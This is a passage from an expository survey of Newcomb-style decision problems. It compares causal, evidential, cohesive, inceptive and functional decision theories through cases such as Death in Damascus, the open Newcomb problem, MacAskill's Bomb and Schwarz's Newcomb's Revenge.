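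They also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets. Schwarz reports in *Why ain'cha rich?* that Ahmed later argued for judging a bet by what the agent can foresee from her evidence when she chooses. Red Sox bettors do a dollar better than Yankees bettors among people who have heard that they will win, and also among people who have heard that they will lose. Yankees bettors come out ahead overall only because nine times in ten they hear that they will win.

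Schwarz replies that judging a theory by expected payoff given the agent's evidence at the time amounts to asking whether it agrees with EDT. He would instead compare people who differ only in what they control. In Newcomb's problem, these are people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, and among them two-boxers always do better. He admits he has no neutral argument for this comparison either, and concludes that "why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* develops a related reply on behalf of a two-boxer, who decides that the mark of rationality is how much wealth one creates in the long run, not how much one has.

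Weatherson thinks followers of EDT can't use the argument, and offers a game in which they do worse than followers of one version of CDT. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon then tries to guess how the coin landed. The demon hasn't seen the toss, but it has predicted the player's strategy almost perfectly.

| Coin | Player announces | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
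|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails | Down | 44 | 0 |

Every player should say "Up" after heads. After tails, a follower of EDT says "Down", because she is confident that the demon has foreseen it and that she will get 44. But this strategy reveals to the demon how the coin landed, so she gets 40 after heads and averages 42. A follower of Dmitri Gallow's causal theory says "Up" both times. The demon learns nothing about the coin and has to guess at random, so she averages 127.

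The 400 accounts for most of the difference, but it plays no part in what either theory recommends after tails, the only point at which they disagree. If that figure were below 60, followers of EDT would come out ahead. Weatherson concludes that it is largely an accident which theory's followers do better. The Binding Principle would excuse EDT here as well, since a follower who could bind herself before the toss would commit to saying "Up" both times. Weatherson's case is therefore a problem for EDT only if the principle is false.

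### A different decision problem

Meacham thinks this is false, and argues from another case by Gibbard and Harper. Weeks ago, Death filled in his appointment book on the basis of a reliable prediction. A man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and he will die tomorrow if he is in the city listed in the book. Under CDT his decision is unstable, because as soon as he settles on one city, he has reason to think Death will be there, and so to prefer the other.

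Some defenders of CDT reply that the man should let a coin decide. If Death can't predict the coin, the man's chance of survival rises from almost nothing to 50%, and the instability tends to disappear. Meacham objects that this changes the problem, because the man had two options and the reply gives him a randomizing device that Death can't predict. Such a device would help him, but so would omniscience, and nobody thinks that excuses a theory from giving good advice to people who aren't omniscient.

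Binding acts also add options that the original agent doesn't have. If Eve could have bound herself, she would have been in a different situation. That she would have been fine there doesn't make the theory's advice any better in her actual situation.

The principle may seem plausible because it resembles the idea that "ought" implies "can". If no rule could keep an unbound Eve in the Garden, it would be unfair to blame any one rule for failing to. Meacham accepts this, but some rules do keep her there. His cohesive decision theory, on which she should do what she would have bound herself to do, permits her to stop. If she planned where to stop, rules like Gauthier's and McClennen's go further and require her to stop there.

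Arntzenius and colleagues could object that an Eve who follows these rules and stops after a hundred pieces turns down a piece that would have done her a little good and no harm, whatever she did afterwards. That brings back the dispute about whether to judge her choices one at a time or by the plan they belong to. Meacham's argument shows that her inability to bind herself doesn't excuse the theory, but it doesn't show that there is anything to excuse, and someone persuaded by the advisors in their cubicles will say that there isn't.

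Greene makes a similar objection using a different power. Suppose a follower of CDT were so charming that she could persuade any predictor to favour her. She would do as well as anyone in Parfit's desert, but it would be absurd to conclude that other followers of CDT die there because they lack charm. They die because the driver foresees that they won't pay. Greene argues that it is equally wrong to say they die because they can't bind themselves.

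Charm is a power over other people, whereas binding is a power over one's own conduct. The difference may matter, because it is more natural to expect the second power of a rational agent. Schwarz is "somewhat sympathetic" to the view that ideally rational agents need a capacity to bind themselves, on which Eve's trouble comes from falling short of the ideal. He attributes the view to Arntzenius and colleagues, although they deny that lacking the capacity is a deficiency in rationality. He has also defended the parallel claim about randomizing, which Meacham thinks is clearly false. A problem that Meacham raises about randomizing applies to binding too. We want to know how agents like ourselves should act, and we can't learn that from a theory restricted to agents with powers we lack. A capacity to bind herself also wouldn't make a follower of CDT rich if the predictor made its forecast before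 she was born.

### The costs that remain

If the Binding Principle is false, Eve's expulsion and the empty box in the open Newcomb problem count against both CDT and EDT. The Yankees bets count against EDT, unless Ahmed and Price are right about them. The ordinary Newcomb problem still counts against CDT, but the "why ain'cha rich?" argument no longer favours EDT, because people who follow EDT also end up poor in some cases. Meacham says one could either ignore riches altogether or be unhappy with both theories.

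CDT has a further difficulty in Reed Richter's variant of the Damascus case. The man starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. If he follows CDT, he walks towards one city until he starts to expect Death there, then turns towards the other, and keeps reversing in this way. He wastes four hours in the desert, although he could have foreseen this and would rather have spent them in a tavern. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and go straight there.

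Meacham treats all these results as demerits to weigh against a theory's merits, and allows that some form of standard theory may still be the best available. But the results also show that an agent can use a theory to compare strategies and rank following that theory below an alternative. An agent who uses EDT to compare whole strategies before she faces an open Newcomb problem will rank leaving the $1,000, whatever she sees, above following EDT. If Eve uses CDT to compare strategies before Satan's first offer, she will rank stopping at a hundred pieces above following CDT. Each would bind herself to the better strategy if she could. Since she can't, she follows a theory that, by its own standard, she would have done better not to adopt.

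## Should you act on a commitment you never had the chance to make?

The agent in Nozick's original story gets no warning, so she has no resolution to keep. As Greene points out, McClennen's resolute choice then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. With a predictor who is 99% accurate, she can expect $11,000, while a resolute chooser who hears of the problem a week early can expect $990,000. The two agents want the same things and follow the same theory, and differ only in when they heard about the predictor.

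Andreou (2008), in *The Newxin puzzle*, uses a case of this kind to argue that a revisionist approach to practical rationality leads further from the standard picture than the debate had suggested. In the puzzle, as Greene describes it, the agent has no warning and can also see what the opaque box contains. Revisionists who think it is rational to keep a resolution because resolute agents end up richer will find it hard to deny that one-boxing without a resolution is also rational, since agents who would do so end up rich in more cases.

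In a footnote that Greene quotes, McClennen leaves open the possibility that an agent might consider "what one would have resolved to do at some antecedent point" if she had thought about it, but he does not develop the idea. Piper argues in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that McClennen's theory implies it, because resolute choice is fundamentally a law of rationality in Kant's sense and does not depend on maximizing utility. McClennen resisted that reading because he wanted to justify resolute choice by its results.

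### Cohesive decision theory

Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do given her initial beliefs. She needs no earlier plan or special willpower.

The rule ranks strategies instead of single acts. A decision problem, in Meacham's sense, consists of an agent's current credences (her degrees of belief), her current utilities and the acts available to her. A *comprehensive strategy* assigns one available act to every possible decision problem, so it is a complete set of instructions for any situation she might ever face. Its cohesive expected utility is

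CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

- CS is the proposition that she acts in accordance with the strategy.
- Each wᵢ is one way the world might be, and the sum runs over all of them.
- iu(wᵢ) is the utility she initially assigns to that possibility.
- ic stands for her initial credences.
- The colon is a placeholder that allows for two versions of the theory. In the evidential version, ic(wᵢ : CS) is her initial credence in wᵢ given that she follows the strategy. In the causal version, it is the credence wᵢ would have if she supposed that she followed the strategy and adjusted her other opinions only as far as that required.

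The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it assigns to her decision problem. Meacham gives a second version for an agent who is unsure what her initial credences were. It averages over the initial credences she now thinks she might have had, and it uses her current utilities.

What she has learned still matters, because it determines which decision problem she is in. In the open Newcomb problem, she faces one decision problem if she sees the million and another if she sees an empty box, and every strategy specifies a choice for each. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and fills the box only for people who would leave the $1,000 whatever they saw. On the evidential version, always leaving the $1,000 is worth $990,000 by her initial credences, and always taking it is worth $11,000. Leaving it only when the box is full does no better than always taking it.

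Under the evidential version, she should therefore one-box even when the boxes are open. She should leave the $1,000 behind whether she sees the million or an empty box, though in the second case she goes home with nothing. Meacham himself lists this among the theory's counterintuitive consequences.

### Where in time is the agent?

Greene argues that neither version is satisfactory. The evidential version gives bad advice in another standard case, the smoking lesion. Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a brain lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Someone who gives up smoking then loses a pleasure without reducing her risk of cancer. Yet not smoking is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, so an evidential theory seems to tell her to abstain. Defenders of EDT reply that once she has noticed her own urge to smoke, her choice gives her no further evidence about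 the lesion (the "tickle defence"). Greene leaves open whether any form of this reply works, and prefers the causal version.

The causal version lets her smoke, but its advice in Newcomb's problem depends on when the prediction happens. Meacham prefers to read the initial credences as the ones she ought to have if she had no evidence at all, in which case she wouldn't know the date. A one-boxing strategy will cause a favourable forecast if she is located before the prediction, but will just lose her $1,000 if she is located after it.

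Let q be her initial credence that she is located before the prediction, and suppose the predictor is almost never wrong. Before the prediction, the one-boxing strategy is worth $1,000,000 and the two-boxing strategy $1,000, a difference of $999,000. After the prediction, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. One-boxing therefore comes out ahead when

q × $999,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000, that is, when q > 0.001.

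Greene gives this threshold. For a predictor with accuracy R, it becomes 0.001 ÷ (2R − 1), which is about 0.00102 at 99% accuracy and 0.005 at 60%. At 50.05% it reaches 1, so commitment is not worthwhile even for an agent who is certain the prediction is still to come.

A threshold of one in a thousand is easy to meet, but the dependence on q is odd. Suppose she spreads her initial credence evenly over 30,000 days, roughly a human lifetime. She should then one-box if the prediction happens on day 40 but two-box if it happens on day 20, even though the boxes and the predictor's accuracy are the same. And if the transparent box holds $500,000, she should one-box only if q is above one half. Greene objects that one-boxers would still do better in all these cases, and doubts that anyone could specify such credences.

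Greene's own proposal, *inceptive maximization*, evaluates an act from an earlier point in time but lets the agent keep her evidence. She should perform the act if, at the beginning, following a plan that included it would have maximized expected utility, even if she never made that plan. The evaluation has to start at the beginning because the best plan can differ from one earlier moment to another. Suppose Joyce's psychologist pays you a million dollars if he predicts that you will refuse his $1,000, and a second psychologist, who made her prediction before his, pays you a billion if she predicts that you will *accept* it. Each is 90% reliable. Between the two predictions, the best plan is to refuse. Before both of them, planning to accept has an expected value of $900,101,000, compared with $100,900,000 for planning to refuse. Under a rule that allowed any earlier moment to count, you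 would therefore have to both accept and refuse the $1,000.

### Why defer to your initial beliefs?

Several people have asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences instead of her current ones. He thinks this complaint is hard to spell out. If "reasonable" means what standard decision theory prescribes, the people making the complaint are assuming that cohesive theory is wrong. If it means what cohesive theory prescribes, the agent is already doing what is reasonable by her current credences. One can still ask why anyone should accept cohesive theory, and he answers that it is justified to the extent that its advice is intuitively correct.

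By that test, cohesive theory has a mixed record. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. EDT recommends staying at home, but cohesive theory recommends going, because the strategy of going and not drinking scores higher than any strategy of staying at home. The formula measures how good it would be to follow a strategy and does not account for the chance that she won't follow it.

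If the alcoholic could bind herself not to drink, going to the bar would be fine. But she can't, and Meacham himself objected to the Binding Principle because an agent who can bind herself is in a different situation from one who can't. Cohesive theory is arguably mistaken in a similar way, since it requires the alcoholic to act as if she had a power she lacks. This problem doesn't directly apply to Newcomb's problem, where nothing stops the agent from leaving the $1,000. Meacham does not fully endorse the theory and offers it mainly to show that a rule can keep unbound agents out of trouble.

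Similar theories developed outside academic philosophy. Under updateless decision theory, an agent should do what her earlier self would have committed to. In the functional decision theory of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017), as Greene quotes them, agents "simply act as they would have ideally pre-committed to act". These agents consider what would follow if their decision procedure gave a different output, rather than where they are in time, and Greene thinks this might solve the problem with dates. According to *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cohesive theory is functional decision theory's closest academic relative and seems to recommend the same choices, apart from differences over counterfactuals.

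That essay also retells Will MacAskill's Bomb case, a much harsher version of the empty open box. You must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand one will cover your home in glitter that takes hours to clean up. The left-hand one contains a live bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because it forecast that you would choose the right-hand box on seeing a bomb in the left. Otherwise it would have left that box empty. Judged in advance, a policy of always taking the left-hand box avoids the cleaning at a tiny risk of death. Under functional decision theory, you should therefore take the box with the bomb, even though you can see the bomb. The essay defends this advice as an account of how "we should force our future selves to be irrational", separate from decision theory. That concedes the point at issue, because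 Parfit made the same claim against Gauthier.

### Committed all along

Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) tries to show that one-boxing is rational by causal decision theory's own standards. Spohn had been a firm two-boxer since 1976 but came to find it "self-pitying" to complain that the predictor rewards irrationality.

If the prediction and the act are correlated and neither causes the other, something else must cause both. Ellery Eells thought some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision. An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about that factor from her act, so Eells concluded that she should two-box. Spohn suggests instead that the decision itself is the common cause. He uses "decision" to mean the beliefs, desires and intention that lead to an act, which can be in place long before the agent acts. If she decides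 to one-box before the predictor examines her, her decision causes both the favourable prediction and the later act, so deciding to one-box has the best expected effects.

Spohn treats the toxin puzzle the same way, since a firm decision before midnight causes both the payment and the drinking. He also imagines a case in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route that doesn't involve smoking. A rational person would then not have the desire, and so would not smoke. But if a gene causes both the desire and the cancer, Spohn agrees with CDT that she may as well smoke. He therefore doesn't accept EDT's general view that an act is worth doing because it would be good news.

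Committing in advance works well for a forewarned agent, but in the usual telling she only starts to deliberate at the boxes. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, just by being rational, and that deliberation reveals this to her. He compares it to believing there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people do without having considered the question. He concedes that it sounds strange to be committed without having reflected, and that this may be the weak part of his account.

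Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a quite different conclusion. Another problem is that an agent who finds, on reflection, that she was undecided is deciding too late to influence the prediction. Spohn's own treatment of late decisions in the toxin case implies that she should take both boxes, the dominant option. His account explains how a committed one-boxer can be rational, but it gives an uncommitted agent no reason to commit to one-boxing once she faces the boxes.

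### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene wants to judge decision theories as a pharmacist judges drugs, by comparing how well people do when they follow each one. By this standard, it doesn't matter that the agent had no warning, because she had some way of making decisions long before she heard of the boxes, and the predictor could base its prediction on that.

A fair trial requires that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of calculation, and that the rewards not depend on which theory someone follows. If a demon killed everyone who follows CDT, that would not count against CDT, just as poisoning the patients who take a flu treatment would not show that the treatment is useless. Newcomb's problem meets the condition on rewards, because the predictor responds only to the act it expects. The trial begins when the agent could first adopt a theory. If the prediction came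 before her birth, Greene thinks the trial would test whatever produced her rather than her rationality. This retreats from the earlier suggestion that "the beginning" might mean the beginning of everything.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, independently reaches a similar test by asking which theory a policy-maker should impose on a whole population, perhaps through education, to make people best off on average. CDT does at least as well as EDT if people's beliefs are correct and their theory affects their welfare only through what they do. In Newcomb's problem, however, the theory may also affect the prediction. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast. Under CDT, each person gains $1,000 but loses Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001. This matches the earlier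 threshold because both comparisons are between a sure $1,000 and a change in the chance of $1,000,000.

Sjölander's result also shows that the predictor's past accuracy doesn't determine whether CDT or EDT wins. If the predictor relies only on people's age, sex and education, teaching everyone a new theory wouldn't change these, so Δ would be zero and CDT would win. If it studies eye movements or brain activity that the theory affects, EDT could win easily.

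A policy-maker clearly has reason to care about such results. It is less clear that the agent at the boxes does, because she is choosing what to take, not which theory people will follow. Greene finds it odd that being rational should put someone at a disadvantage when her beliefs, abilities and luck are as good as anyone else's. But Greene also says that people who judge rationality by the effects of acts should accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off, and a committed two-boxer can accept this.

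### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz questions whether one-boxers really end up better off. He attributes to Spohn the suggestion that perhaps we should all bind ourselves now to one-box in case we ever meet Newcomb's predictor, and he replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. You again face an opaque box and a transparent one with $1,000 in it, but this time a demon has tried to work out what you would do in the *original* problem. She put $1 million in the opaque box if she concluded that you would two-box there, and nothing if she concluded that you would one-box.

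Suppose the opaque box contains $1,000,000 only if the predictor expects you to take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Everyone should take both boxes in this new case, so people disposed to two-box in the original leave with $1,001,000, while people disposed to one-box in it leave with $1,000. Schwarz thinks this case is no more far-fetched or unfair than the original, so we can't tell which disposition pays better without knowing more about the world.

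A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that such demons are much rarer, because people often decide whether to trust someone by judging her character, and those who would honour the trust benefit. Another replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, so many everyday cases may not be Newcomb problems. The first commenter is probably right that people are rewarded for being trustworthy more often than they are punished for it, and the difference in frequency needn't be large. With nearly perfect predictors, a disposition to one-box gains $999,000 in the original problem and loses $1,000,000 in the Revenge, so it has a positive expected gain if the original is just over 0.1% more likely than the Revenge.

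But this makes the case for one-boxing depend on how common each kind of predictor is, which is awkward for cohesive theory in particular. A comprehensive strategy covers every problem the agent might face, so its score includes what she would lose in the Revenge. If her initial credences made the Revenge more likely than the original problem, the best strategy could include two-boxing in the original even on the evidential version of the theory. She would then have to two-box even though she knew that she was in the original problem and that no such demon was involved.

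A one-boxer could instead object that the Revenge rewards a choice in some other problem. Newcomb's predictor responds to what you will do with the boxes in front of you, whereas the demon's decision doesn't depend on what you will do with hers. This difference is real, but Greene's conditions for a fair trial don't exclude the Revenge, since the demon responds to a choice and not to a theory. The conditions don't need to exclude it, because Greene compares theories within each problem and doubts that any theory does best in all of them. By that standard, one-boxing is still the successful policy in the original problem, and taking both boxes is right in the Revenge. However, a one-boxer who claims that her disposition makes people richer over a whole life has to show that Newcomb's predictor is more common than the demon.
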